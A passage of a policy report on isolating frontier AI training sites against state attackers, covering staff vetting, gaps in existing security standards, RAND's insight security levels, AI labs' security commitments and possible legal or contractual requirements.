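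Vetting is the hardest of these decisions. In Thiergart and colleagues' scheme, staff fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the US government's background disclosure form. For the two highest of the five grades, the company also conducts verified interviews with the applicant and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months for the lowest grade and every 13 months for the highest.

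A company vetting staff can check their answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use. Government investigators can also search intelligence records, and lying to them is a crime. A recruit prepared by a foreign intelligence service may have clean public records and well-rehearsed references, so private vetting is weakest against the people an SL5 site most needs to catch. Thiergart and colleagues accept that companies may need classified contracts, shared government information or new legal powers to vet staff adequately.

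There is also no agreed way to compare the screening of people who aren't US citizens. State laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely a company can monitor its staff, which matters because several leading labs are based in California.

At the highest level of their framework, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues limit access to particular insights to people cleared under a single national system, and they rule out routine sharing with foreign staff. They also allow an "equivalent verification process" but don't define "equivalent". A lab could get some evidence of whether its own process is equivalent by asking a government to check the people who have custody of its model weights. If the government found even one foreign agent whom the lab had missed, nobody should treat the two processes as equivalent. Finding none would only modestly support the lab's process, because the government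 misses spies too.

Calling a site "accredited" doesn't tell readers which version of the standard it met, who approved it, or what encryption, shielding and vetting the lab chose. A useful certificate would include these details.

### Certificates a lab may already have

A lab might offer its existing security certificates as evidence instead. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, compared the most widely used standards, including SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, with the needs of data centres that train frontier models. Its report, *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), considers sites with a single owner and a single user. The main finding is that these standards work well in the settings they were designed for, but were not designed for AI training.

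Some of the gaps FAI found directly affect isolation. Existing standards don't define weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical data, so an auditor could approve a site without asking where the checkpoints are. Standard defences focus on traffic into and out of a data centre, but most traffic in a training cluster moves between its own machines, at volumes that ordinary inspection equipment may not be able to handle. Outside classified settings, the standards rarely require enough protection against emissions.

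FAI also warned about the management plane, the systems administrators use to control the machines. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST publication, describes one part of it, the baseboard management controller. This is a small extra processor in servers that can restart the machine and change its firmware without involving the operating system. These controllers have their own network, so an assessor who traces only the cables that carry training data could certify a site as isolated while its management network still had a route to the outside.

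Guo and Tomlinson also point out that traditional audits check a system at a single point in time, while AI systems change constantly. They recommend continuous, automatic records of who accessed which data. On an isolated network, the lab can't stream those records to an outside auditor, so the auditor has to visit the site regularly to read them.

Until there is a standard for AI data centres, FAI recommends starting from a proven set of controls and adding an overlay for AI. The SL5 standard already takes this approach, though FAI suggests starting from the high-impact baseline of SP 800-53 rather than Impact Level 6. FAI's near-term recommendations include isolating management networks but don't include isolating the whole site.

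### What other texts require against top states

Guo and Tomlinson name state-sponsored actors among the attackers that AI data centres face, but don't require isolation. They say operators "sometimes" need physical air gaps, but the reason they give is to keep training data untainted and legally compliant, not to prevent theft of weights. They say some high-security sites can limit the rate of data through their gateways, but don't suggest a figure.

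The draft's model of a data centre has four zones, one of which connects the site to outside networks such as the internet and handles customers' requests. The designer of an SL5 site would have to remove that connection or redesign the zone. The draft also leaves buildings, staff and supply chains to a separate effort, so a site that followed all of it would still have to meet most of the physical requirements.

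The latest RAND framework is much stricter. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published it on 20 July 2026 to cover research know-how, which they call "algorithmic insights". Its five "insight security levels", ISL1 to ISL5, use the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. At ISL4, a company runs its most sensitive production work on air-gapped networks, by which RAND means networks physically isolated from the public internet.

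At ISL5, the most-protected insights would be kept in environments with no outside network connection. Staff couldn't work on them remotely or discuss them outside approved areas. The company might have to house people on site and restrict their travel. People in the most sensitive compartments couldn't have access to any others. The buildings would meet the government's SCIF construction standard, and the most sensitive programs would run only on formally verified systems software.

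Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say in their discussion of ISL5 that it needs complete isolation, but their detailed list of ISL5 measures doesn't include this as a separate item. An assessor who worked from the list alone would find only the weaker air gap carried over from ISL4. The discussion is the better guide, since a site isolated from the public internet could still be connected to the company's own offices.

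A lab can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. It might protect its weights at the top level and its insights at ISL2 if it thought attackers were much more likely to target the weights. But the people who run an isolated training site inevitably know a lot about how the lab trains its models, so the lab would have to trust them not to disclose it.

The leading companies' own policies are harder to compare because the companies rewrite them often. Their 2025 versions all stopped short of SL5:

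- *Anthropic.* Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) set a security standard, ASL-3, aimed mainly at criminals, other non-state groups and ordinary insiders. It put state programmes that specifically target the company out of scope. Anthropic has since replaced this version.
- *Google DeepMind.* Version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) used RAND's levels directly. The highest it recommended was SL4, for models that could fully automate AI research.
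- *OpenAI.* Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025) said the company would halt development of a model that reached its "Critical" capability level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It didn't say what those controls would be.

Google DeepMind chose a security level one below what the SL5 standard requires for the same kind of lab. This is a large gap, because the higher level requires a network with no outside connections, while the lower one allows a protected setup with a few managed connections.

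| Text | Version | Strongest attacker it covers | Isolation | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Tomlinson (NIST SP 800-239) | Initial public draft, July 2026 | State-sponsored actors, with no level of capability given | Mentioned as sometimes necessary for training data | No, it is voluntary for companies |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (ISL5) | July 2026 | Top-priority state operations (OC5) | Part of ISL5 for the most-protected insights | No, companies choose which insights to protect |
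| Anthropic's policy | 2.2, May 2025, since replaced | Mainly non-state groups, under ASL-3 | Not required | Company policy |
| Google DeepMind's framework | 3, September 2025 | Standard state operations (OC4), through RAND's SL4 | Not required; SL4 allows managed connections | Company policy |
| OpenAI's framework | 2, April 2025 | Not tied to RAND's classes | Not required; controls for "Critical" not specified | Company policy |

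### Whether anyone has to isolate a model

No law, audit requirement or company commitment made public by early October 2026 obliges a developer to train on an isolated network. Any future obligation may well come through government contracts. The law firm Wiley Rein argues in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that procurement rules may eventually incorporate the NIST draft, as they did SP 800-53, which federal contractors already have to implement. NIST stopped taking comments on the draft on 25 September 2026 and could still change the wording.

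The SL5 standard is an overlay on SP 800-53, so a government agency could, without waiting for NIST, write a contract that requires a lab to train or run its models under the standard. The contract could also name an independent assessor, which would fill the largest gap in version 0.1. Even if the lab certified itself, it would have more reason to be honest, because knowingly misstating its compliance to get paid by the US government would risk heavy penalties under the False Claims Act.

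State law is a weaker way to enforce isolation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they secure unreleased weights, but the law doesn't prescribe a method. A lab that committed to isolated training in its framework would have to carry it out or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. That fine is far less than an isolated site would cost, and the lab could drop the commitment by publishing a revised framework with its reasons for the change.
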